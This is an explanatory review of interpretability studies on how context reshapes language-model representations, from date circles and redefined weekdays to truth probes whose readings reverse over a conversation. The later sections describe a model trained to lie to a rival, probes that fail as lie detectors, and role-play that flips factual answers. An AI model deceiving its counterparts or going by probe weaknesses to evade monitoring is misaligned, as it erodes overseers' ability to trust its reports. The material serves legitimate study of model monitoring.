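Each prompt describes three people doing the same thing at different times, then ends with a sentence to be completed with one of their names. Guessing among the names would be right a third of the time. The researchers wrote 2,000 to 3,000 prompts for each task and mainly tested the instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma-2-2B. They fitted the shapes to activations from prompts that the model had completed correctly, and labeled each activation with the correct person's time.

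The table gives the best shape at the last token of the prompt, with the range of scores across the three models. For the last column, the researchers shuffled the labels among the prompts.

| Times in the prompt | Question | Best shape | Score | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | Who was first? | Circle | 2.5–3.3 | 0.8–1.0 |
| Clock times | Who did it most recently? | Circle (semicircle in Gemma) | 1.1–1.3 | 0.7–1.0 |
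| Start dates and durations | Whose event ends first? | Logarithmic line | 2.8–3.4 | 0.4–0.5 |
| Intervals, such as "every 3 days" | Who does it most often? | Logarithmic line | 3.7–3.9 | 0.2–0.5 |
| Historical events, 1900–2000 | Who is oldest? | Semicircle | 2.0–2.2 | 0.5–0.7 |
| Dates | Who did it in a named season? | Clusters | 7.0–8.5 | 0.9–1.0 |
| Dates | Who did it in a warm (or cold) month? | No clear winner | 6.5–7.5 | 0.2–0.4 |
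| Clock times | Who did it in the morning (or evening, and so on)? | Clusters | 7.1–8.8 | 0.9–1.0 |

Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters had almost the same best shapes, and so did most of the versions without instruction tuning.

On a logarithmic line, the distance between two durations depends on their ratio, so one day and two days are as far apart as one year and two years. Tiblias and colleagues warn that this result may come from their data, because the durations in their prompts are spaced roughly logarithmically. In a separate test, they labeled each duration prompt with both the event's length and its start date. The activations fitted a flat sheet, with length along one axis and start date along the other.

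The clock times fit poorly, with scores barely above those for shuffled labels. The activations form a clear circle at the clock time itself, but not at the end of the prompt. These prompts also give the current time, as in "It is now 19:37", and the researchers suspect that the two times interfere with each other.

### What a good fit leaves open

For dates in Llama-3.2-3B, the circle scored 2.27 and the semicircle 2.15 across 500 resamples of the data. The resampling shows that the circle's lead is statistically reliable, though small. Tiblias and colleagues suggest that the same activations may support several shapes at once.

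The scoring also favors some shapes over others when there is no structure to find. With shuffled labels, a circle scores up to 1.0 and a logarithmic line only about 0.5. A projection that scatters points at random still gets many distances roughly right. For points scattered in a bell curve at the best possible scale, the expected score is about 1.0 on a circle and 0.55 on a straight line. A narrow win for the circle, as with the clock times, may therefore mean little. The same caution applies to Tiblias and colleagues' finding that the locations of cities fit a sphere better than a flat map, by 0.30 to 0.37, because a sphere probably has an advantage too.

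A more basic problem, which Gurnee and Tegmark raised about their own world map, is that *W* could place the months around a circle even if the model had 12 unrelated directions for them. *W* would still do well on new prompts about the same months. Shuffling the labels among prompts doesn't rule this out, because it also breaks the link between each month and its own label. A fairer control would assign each month a random position and use it in all prompts, as in Hewitt and Liang's control tasks. Researchers could also leave one month out when fitting *W* and check whether it falls between its neighbours. The evidence for the month circle itself is stronger, because Engels and colleagues found it without labels.

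The clusters are even less informative about shape. Tiblias and colleagues point out that two groups fit every shape equally well, so SMDS can't determine a shape for warm and cold months. Four groups have nearly the same problem, because a linear projection into three dimensions can usually map the four group averages onto any four points. The high scores for seasons show that the groups are tight and well separated, but they don't show that the model represents the seasons as unordered.

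### Years on a logarithmic scale

SMDS can select only from the candidate shapes it is given. Tiblias and colleagues gave it seven, and the curve that *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models* found for twentieth-century years isn't one of them.

That study used activations from layer 7 of GPT-2 small, in the subspace where Engels and colleagues' group of SAE features had shown a circle for the years. In three dimensions, the years formed a single curve. The researchers measured distance along it by linking each activation to its ten nearest neighbours and adding up the short steps along these links. The years were in almost exact chronological order along the curve, with a rank correlation above 0.99.

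If two activations have length 1, their squared distance is 2 − 2 × their cosine similarity. Suppose the similarity between two nearby values is 1 − *c* × gap², where the gap is how far apart the values are in meaning and *c* is a constant. The distance is then √(2*c*) × gap. Adding up short steps therefore gives a length proportional to the total gap, however much the curve bends.

Recent years were further apart, however, so the measured lengths were not proportional to the number of years. They fitted a scale of log(2019 − year) much better, with a correlation of 0.99. The researchers chose 2019 because OpenAI released GPT-2 that year. On this scale, the step from 1900 to 1910 is log(119/109), or 0.09, while the step from 1989 to 1999 is log(30/20), or 0.41, more than four times as long.

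*The Other Mind* reports a similar pattern in single neurons. In all ten open models it examined, MLP neurons that respond to particular years followed the logarithm of the distance from 2025, at least to some extent. The pattern was sharper in larger models.

The logarithmic shapes that Tiblias and colleagues tested use the logarithm of the label, so they can't describe a scale that counts back from the present. Of the seven shapes, the semicircle fit historical events best, but an untested shape might fit better. The researchers' group, UKP Lab, has a software package called *SMDS by Shape Wizards* that adds other shapes, such as hierarchies, and lets users supply their own target positions. These options help only if someone has already thought of the right shape.

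### Adding noise

To test whether the model uses the dimensions that SMDS finds, Tiblias and colleagues added random noise to the activation at the date's last token, in the first layer of Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy fell as the noise grew, even when they limited the noise to two of the activation's 3,072 dimensions. Noise in random dimensions had no detectable effect unless it covered about 100 or more dimensions.

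This is good evidence that the model needs the information in those dimensions, but it doesn't test whether the months form a circle. In the first layer, the activation at "March" is still mostly the starting vector for the word, so noise that blurs the differences between months will make the question harder to answer whatever shape they form. A better test would be to move a date along the circle and check whether the answer changes as predicted, as Engels and colleagues did with weekdays. The noise had less effect in later layers, perhaps because the information had already spread to other tokens.

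Tiblias and colleagues also found that the Llama models were more accurate on tasks where the shape fitted better, with a correlation of 0.56. Much of that correlation comes from differences between the tasks. The questions about seasons and parts of the day have some of the highest fit scores and are also among the easiest. Without those two tasks, and leaving out warm and cold months, the published averages give a correlation of only about 0.19.

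Tiblias and colleagues found no significant correlation across the three main models. Qwen2.5-3B had the best-fitting season clusters of the three, but answered only 26 per cent of the season questions correctly, worse than guessing. They suggest that some models organise the information well but fail to use it when they answer.

### The same dates, three questions

The study's central result is that changing only the question at the end of the prompt changes how the model arranges dates at the last token. In Llama-3.2-3B, the dates form a circle at the token where each date ends. At the last token of the prompt, they still form a circle if the question is who was first, but they form four clusters if it is who did something in a particular season, and two if it is about a warm or cold month. Tiblias and colleagues propose that the model represents the dates on a circle, transforms the circle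 to suit the question, and picks the answer from the result.

The clusters may have a simpler explanation, which is that the question already contains the label SMDS uses. The season question ends with words such as "in spring is", and the right person's date is in spring by design, so the label appears just before the token where the researchers read the activation. Attention could produce a tight cluster just by copying "spring" to that token, without the model using any of the dates. The clusters in Llama-3.2-3B were clearest at layer 2, which fits this explanation. The questions about warm months and parts of the day have the same problem. A better prompt would ask which season Bob was born in, because the wording could then be the same for every date.

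The question about who was first doesn't mention a date, so the circle at the last token must come from earlier in the prompt. The fit is worse at the last token than at the date itself, perhaps because later tokens also carry information about the rest of the text. A line would be more useful than a circle for finding the earliest date in a year, because a circle puts 31 December next to 1 January. The model may therefore have copied the dates without adapting their arrangement to the question.

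It may not even have singled out the right person's date. In both sample prompts that Tiblias and colleagues print for this question, the three dates are within a month of one another. If most prompts are like this, an average of all three dates would also form a circle.

### Redefining the week

In *Context Is King*, David and Fomin (2026) ran a stronger test of whether context can rearrange a concept. Their prompts state a new order for the days of the week, such as one that starts with Wednesday and Monday, and say that the normal order no longer applies. They averaged the activations for each day at the last token of the prompt, three quarters of the way through the layers. They compared the distances between these averages with the distances implied by the new cycle and by the usual one. The table gives the rank correlations for Gemma-31B, averaged over ten random orders.

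| Order compared with | Days | Months | Clock hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Usual | −0.03 | 0.05 | −0.05 |

The new order appeared even when the prompt only mentioned a day or contained a short story about it. It therefore does not depend on the questions in some of the prompts about which day comes a certain number of steps after another. Averaging over those questions could produce the new order by itself, because days that are close together in the order share many of their answers. The position of the days in the stated list does not explain the result either, because the first and last days on the list were close together in the activations, as they should be in a cycle.

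David and Fomin found a different kind of shape when they arranged the seven days in a family tree, with some days as the "parents" of others. The activations sorted the days by their level in the tree, with a correlation of 0.67 in Gemma-31B and 0.68 in Qwen-27B. When they used activation patching to swap one day's activation for another's, the model named the day that follows the other one in the new order. This supports the claim that the models use the new arrangement, although the test covered only two orders per model.

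At the token that names the day, the activations kept the usual order of the week, and the new order appeared only towards the end of the sentence. The order a researcher finds therefore depends on where in the text they look.

Whether the order changes also depends on the size of the model. Qwen-9B kept the usual order even at the end of the prompt, and Llama-3.1-8B didn't form the new order. Tiblias and colleagues' main models are even smaller, so larger models might rearrange dates more than theirs did.

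Even in large models, a new question may move a shape while largely preserving its form. David and Fomin asked 36 kinds of question about a family tree of made-up items. The kind of question accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in where the items lay, but the items largely kept their relative arrangement, with a correlation of 0.70. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) report in *The Representational Geometry of Number* that the relations between numbers similarly stay stable from task to task, although each task places the numbers in a different subspace.

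If dates behave the same way, a projection fitted to activations from one question could fail on another even though the circle is intact. Researchers could check this by fitting *W* on one question, testing it on a second, and then refitting it on the second. If the circle appears only under the new projection, the dates have moved in activation space but still form a circle.

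## True and false answers: how a conversation changes what a direction reads

A question at the end of a prompt can change how a model arranges dates. A conversation adds far more text, some of which may make claims about what a probe is meant to measure. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked a direction that separates true answers from false ones. By the end of some conversations, false answers scored higher on it than true ones.

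### Fitting a direction for factual answers

The Google DeepMind researchers mainly studied the chat version of Gemma 3 27B. They collected yes/no questions about the model itself and basic science, such as whether sound can travel through the vacuum of space. They balanced the set so that "Yes" was right as often as "No".

The researchers gave the model each question twice, once with "Yes" already filled in as its reply and once with "No", and saved the activation at that word. They then trained a logistic regression on 90 per cent of the questions to predict whether the filled-in answer was true. The regression couldn't succeed by detecting the word "Yes", because "Yes" was wrong half the time. Filling in both answers also let the researchers score answers the model would never have given by itself.

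They summarise the scores of a set of questions with a margin:

margin = sum over all questions of (score of the true answer − score of the false answer)

Here is an example with two questions, before and after a conversation:

| | True answer | False answer | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, before | 3 | −2 | 5 |
| Question 2, before | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| Question 1, after | −2 | 2 | −4 |
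| Question 2, after | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The margin falls from 7 to −3, although the probe still ranks the two answers to question 2 correctly. The margin can also stay the same when the probe's classifications change. If a conversation lowered all four of the original scores by 4, the probe would classify every answer as false, but the margin would still be 7.

### Opposite day

The first probe was trained only on questions with no text before them. Lampinen and colleagues tested it with a short prompt in which the user announces that today is opposite day and asks for the opposite of every real answer. Two sample questions with wrong replies follow. After the announcement, the probe separated true and false answers to new questions much less well. After the samples, it scored false answers higher than true ones. A direction for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and so did both directions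 in Qwen3 14B, though less clearly.

Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the probe was detecting which answer the model is supposed to give. In an ordinary chat that is also the true answer, so training on ordinary questions couldn't separate the two. The researchers added opposite-day versions of the questions to the training set, still labelled by what is true, because a direction for the expected answer would get these wrong. The results below come from this more robust probe unless stated otherwise.

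### Consciousness and chakras

Lampinen and colleagues then used two longer conversations. In one, taken from an earlier paper, a user and a model discuss whether the model is conscious. In the other, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. Gemma wrote neither conversation, but the researchers replayed the text as if it had and added their test questions at various points. The table shows the percentage of these questions that Gemma itself answered correctly.

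| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| The model's identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | – |
| Chakras | 77.8 | – | – | 0 |

The probe's margin followed much the same pattern, staying roughly stable for general questions and becoming negative for questions about the conversation's topic. People may dispute the right answer to "Do you experience qualia?" (subjective experiences), but the order of the two answers reversed regardless of which is right, and the chakra questions are less open to dispute. The sets may be small, since 86.4 and 36.4 per cent would fit 19 and 8 right answers out of 22.

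The general questions are stable partly because Lampinen and colleagues chose the layer by how well the probe did on held-out general questions, including questions placed inside these same conversations. But other layers gave similar results. A probe could read factuality reliably from about a third of the way through the model, and the reversal was present and fairly constant from that point on.

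It made little difference who had written the conversation. When the researchers had the consciousness conversation with Gemma itself, keeping the user's side as close to the original as they could, the scores reversed in a similar way. Model size made more difference, as Gemma 3 12B showed a somewhat weaker reversal and the 4B model hardly any. Qwen3 14B got only 52.2 per cent of the consciousness questions right without any conversation, so there was no reliable baseline for measuring a change.

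Stories had a much weaker effect. The scores barely moved when the model wrote a science-fiction story, at a user's request, about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a conscious language model named Gemma moved them somewhat more, but far less than the conversations did. Lampinen and colleagues infer that playing a role changes the representation more than reading fiction does. The stories also differ from the conversations in subject and wording, so a better test would present the same text once as a conversation and once as a story.

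### The same push with opposite effects

The probe reads an answer already in the text, so changing the activation there can't change which answer the model gives. To test causality, Lampinen and colleagues fitted another direction at the token just before the answer, where it predicts whether the answer will be "Yes" or "No".

Without a conversation, pushing activations along this direction made Gemma more likely to answer "Yes" to questions about chakras. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it more likely to answer "No". For questions about consciousness, the push had a similar effect with and without the conversation. A researcher who tests a steering vector only on short prompts could miss a reversal like this, and even a test in one long conversation doesn't guarantee the same effect in another. The experiment doesn't show that the model uses the factuality direction itself,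 which comes from a different token.

### Belief, role or faulty probe

The reversal could mean that the conversation changes what the model believes. The model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, so the changed belief could exist only in the activations and would disappear when a new conversation starts. The reversal could also mean that the model represents what the character it is playing would say, or that the probe never measured truth. These last two explanations are compatible, because a probe might detect the character's opinion while the truth is represented elsewhere in the same activation.

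Lampinen and colleagues favour the role explanation, and two of their experiments support it. In the first, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious, and the scores swing back and forth depending on which side is speaking. It would be odd for a belief to switch with every speaker. In the second, they added an exchange to the end of the chakras conversation in which the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin for the chakra questions then moved much of the way back, though not above zero. But the margin for general questions also fell, which the role explanation doesn't obviously predict.

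The best evidence that the probe is at fault comes from a small game. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) trained Gemma-2-9B to report a secret value, 0 or 1, truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe trained only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals, so it ranked them almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUC of 1.000 on the same activations.

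A probe could have read the truth all along. With allies, the true value and the answer the task requires are the same label, so a "truth probe" and a "required-answer probe" are the same probe. With rivals, the two labels are opposites, so the probe's AUCs against them must add up to 1 (here 0.006 and 0.994). Jayabahu points out that the second probe also had about twice as many training examples, and that the prompt states the secret value, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it.

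Adding opposite-day prompts is the same remedy, and in Gemma 3 the scores reversed anyway. That counts against the simplest version of the faulty-probe reading, but the probe could still be using a direction for "what this speaker sincerely holds". Such a direction would fit all the training data, including opposite day, when the speaker knows the right answer and inverts it. It would still reverse after the chakras conversation, in which the speaker presents its claims as true. To rule this out, researchers would need to train the probe on characters who sincerely assert falsehoods, with labels for what is actually true. If that probe still found the right answers about chakras at the end of the conversation, the model's activations would have encoded the truth throughout.

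Such a test needs a definition of what the model treats as true outside the role. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) uses the answer the ordinary assistant gives in all five samples and drops questions where that answer is wrong. It then checks whether probes can recover the answer while the model plays a character who disagrees with it.

A model's behaviour can help to distinguish a role it is playing from a belief it holds. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B play historical figures. They measured how truth probes scored claims that those figures accepted and we now reject, such as the existence of the luminiferous aether in Darwin's case. They scaled the scores so that the average false statement was at 0 and the average true one at 1. They also wrote such claims into the conversation as the model's own statements,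 challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree", and separately asked questions whose answers depend on the claim.

| Training | Change in probe score | Defends the claim | Reasons from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Fuller character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that makes the model broadly harmful | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The last row uses other claims, such as denials of historical atrocities, so it isn't strictly comparable. Still, a model that drops a claim at the first challenge seems more likely to be playing a role than to believe the claim. Running these two tests after the chakras conversation would be informative.

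Sturgeon and colleagues found that prompting the model to play a character changed its truth representation little. This seems to conflict with the reversal in Gemma, but the models and probes differ, and a prompt that describes Darwin differs from many turns of conversation in which the model has already made the claims. *Not One Belief* (2026) is closer to the Gemma set-up. It fitted a probe on a model's first answer, kept the probe fixed, and followed its reading after the user spoke again. In Qwen2.5-7B, the reading moved with the answer the model kept, which suggests that the probe tracks the model's current position, whether or not that position is true.

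On balance, the role explanation fits best, and the probe reads the answer that suits the role Gemma is playing. None of these experiments shows whether Gemma also represents the true answer about chakras elsewhere.

### Words on a random walk

Truth is a hard case because nobody can observe which statements a model represents as true, but researchers know the structure of an artificial task exactly. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025, *ICLR*) placed unrelated words such as "apple", "car" and "bird" at random on a grid, then took a random walk between neighbouring words and listed each word they reached. They gave Llama-3.1-8B only this list. As the list grew, the average activations for the words at layer 26 took on the arrangement of the grid.

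To measure this, Park and colleagues used the Dirichlet energy, which adds up the squared distances between words that are neighbours on the grid:

energy = sum over neighbouring words *i* and *j* of ‖*h*ᵢ − *h*ⱼ‖²

Suppose apple is next to car, car is next to bird, and each activation is a single number. If the three words sit at 0, 4 and 1, the energy is 16 + 9 = 25. If they sit at 0, 1 and 2, it is 1 + 1 = 2. Giving all the words the same activation would reduce the energy to 0, but this didn't happen. The energy was lowest shortly before the model's accuracy at naming a valid next word began to rise steeply.

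A model can keep the old meanings of words while it learns new relations between them. When words were arranged on a ring with "apple" and "orange" on opposite sides, the two were close together at layer 6 but on opposite sides at layer 26. When Park and colleagues put the weekdays on a ring in a scrambled order, the first two principal components still showed the normal week, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth, but the model learned to follow the new order. This may explain why David and Fomin didn't find a redefined week in the same model. They compared overall distances, which depend most on the largest components. Their prompts also stated the new order instead of giving a long list of examples.

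Researchers dispute whether the model needs the grid to do the task. According to *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a much simpler rule is enough, which is to predict "car" after "apple" if "car" followed "apple" earlier. Attention heads that carry out this rule are common in language models, and switching them off made the model substantially worse at the task. The grid could then be a side effect. If attention copies part of each word's activation onto the next word's, the activations of neighbouring words will become more alike, whether or not the model later uses the resemblance.

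*Belief or Circuitry?* (2026) tested this by mixing walks on two graphs in one text, and argues that the results don't fit a mechanism that only counts which word follows which. *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026) reports that a model that has formed such an arrangement may still be unable to do much with it. In one of the paper's tests, an instruction comes between the walk and the word to be predicted.

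### Context as a displacement

If context moves activations, one can measure the movement itself. Hu, Niu and Varma (2026), in *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, define it as

displacement = activation of the word in a context − activation of the word in a neutral sentence

The study's neutral sentence is "Thinking of the following concept: piano", with a different word each time. Five other sentences prompt the model for the concept's category, its sensory properties, a typical situation, the feelings it evokes, or general knowledge about it. The study covers about 1,000 English words and 23 models from six families, none of them tuned for chat.

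The displacement differed from word to word. The main direction of variation accounted for only 7 to 15 per cent of the total variation, so no single vector describes the effect of a context. But the displacements also had much in common. The spread that Hu and colleagues report corresponds to a typical angle of about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, whereas unrelated directions would be at about 90 degrees.

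The individual part has some structure. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less, and concrete words moved in more uniform directions than abstract ones, though these correlations were modest (mostly between −0.2 and −0.4). The pattern also carried over between models. To predict how "piano" moves in Llama, the researchers found the words that move like it in Qwen and took a weighted average of those words' displacements in Llama. These predictions were clearly better than ones made with shuffled weights.

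Displacements also explain when a factuality margin can reverse. If *w* is the probe's direction, then

new margin = old margin + sum of *w* · (displacement of the true answer − displacement of the false answer)

For question 1 in the earlier example, the true answer moves by −5 along the probe's direction and the false one by +4, so the difference between them falls from 5 to −4. A shift that moves every answer equally would leave this difference unchanged, and preceding text mostly shifts the weekdays in that way. To produce the reversal in Gemma, the conversation must therefore move true and false answers differently, mainly on its own topic. Hu and colleagues studied single words in short templates, so their results don't show how a long conversation does this.

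### What a sparse autoencoder assumes about a text

An SAE has the same problem as a fixed probe if its features change their meaning as a text goes on. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) argues that the problem comes from how SAEs are trained. An SAE's loss is a sum over tokens, with a separate sparsity penalty for each one. Minimising this sum is statistically equivalent to assuming that each token's features are independent of those on earlier tokens, and that the typical number of active features stays the same throughout a text.

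Activations in real models don't behave like this. Lubana and colleagues found that activations occupy steadily more dimensions as the text goes on, and that the correlation between neighbouring tokens also changes. Combining the activations from the previous 500 tokens could reproduce up to 80 per cent of the variance in the current one. They also proved that if an SAE is allowed too few features to match the local shape of the data, nearby activations will switch on different sets of features, much as when an SAE tiles a curve.

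The assumption is weaker in practice than in theory. A trained encoder can activate more features late in a text if its design allows the number to vary, as BatchTopK does, and related features can be active on consecutive tokens. But training doesn't reward the encoder for finding such continuity.

As a remedy, Lubana and colleagues propose Temporal Feature Analysis, which splits each activation in two:

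activation = predictable part + novel part

An attention layer computes the predictable part of each activation from the earlier tokens, and a standard sparse code describes the rest, the novel part. Only the novel part has to be sparse and independent from token to token. On Gemma-2-2B, the method reconstructed activations about as well as ordinary SAEs did.

The predictable part changed slowly, grouped the tokens of a story by event, and separated the user's words from the assistant's in chats. The novel part resembled ordinary SAE features, with labels such as "optimism" or "slang". In sentences like "The old man the boat", where "man" is a verb, the predictable part linked the words according to the correct reading, while SAE features matched the misleading one.

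Lubana and colleagues also repeated the random-walk experiment. The predictable part clearly showed the graph's arrangement, while SAE features showed it only partially. For four of the nine words, the model's next prediction changed to fit the graph when they replaced the last word's activation with another word's predictable part. No edit based on SAE features or on the novel part had this effect.

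Four out of nine is a modest success, and Lubana and colleagues report no other intervention. They acknowledge that the novel parts of successive tokens may not be independent. The method also worked less well in a late layer of Llama, where the novel part accounted for most of the reconstruction. They didn't test true and false answers, so we don't know whether the predictable part would show the reversal that Lampinen and colleagues found.
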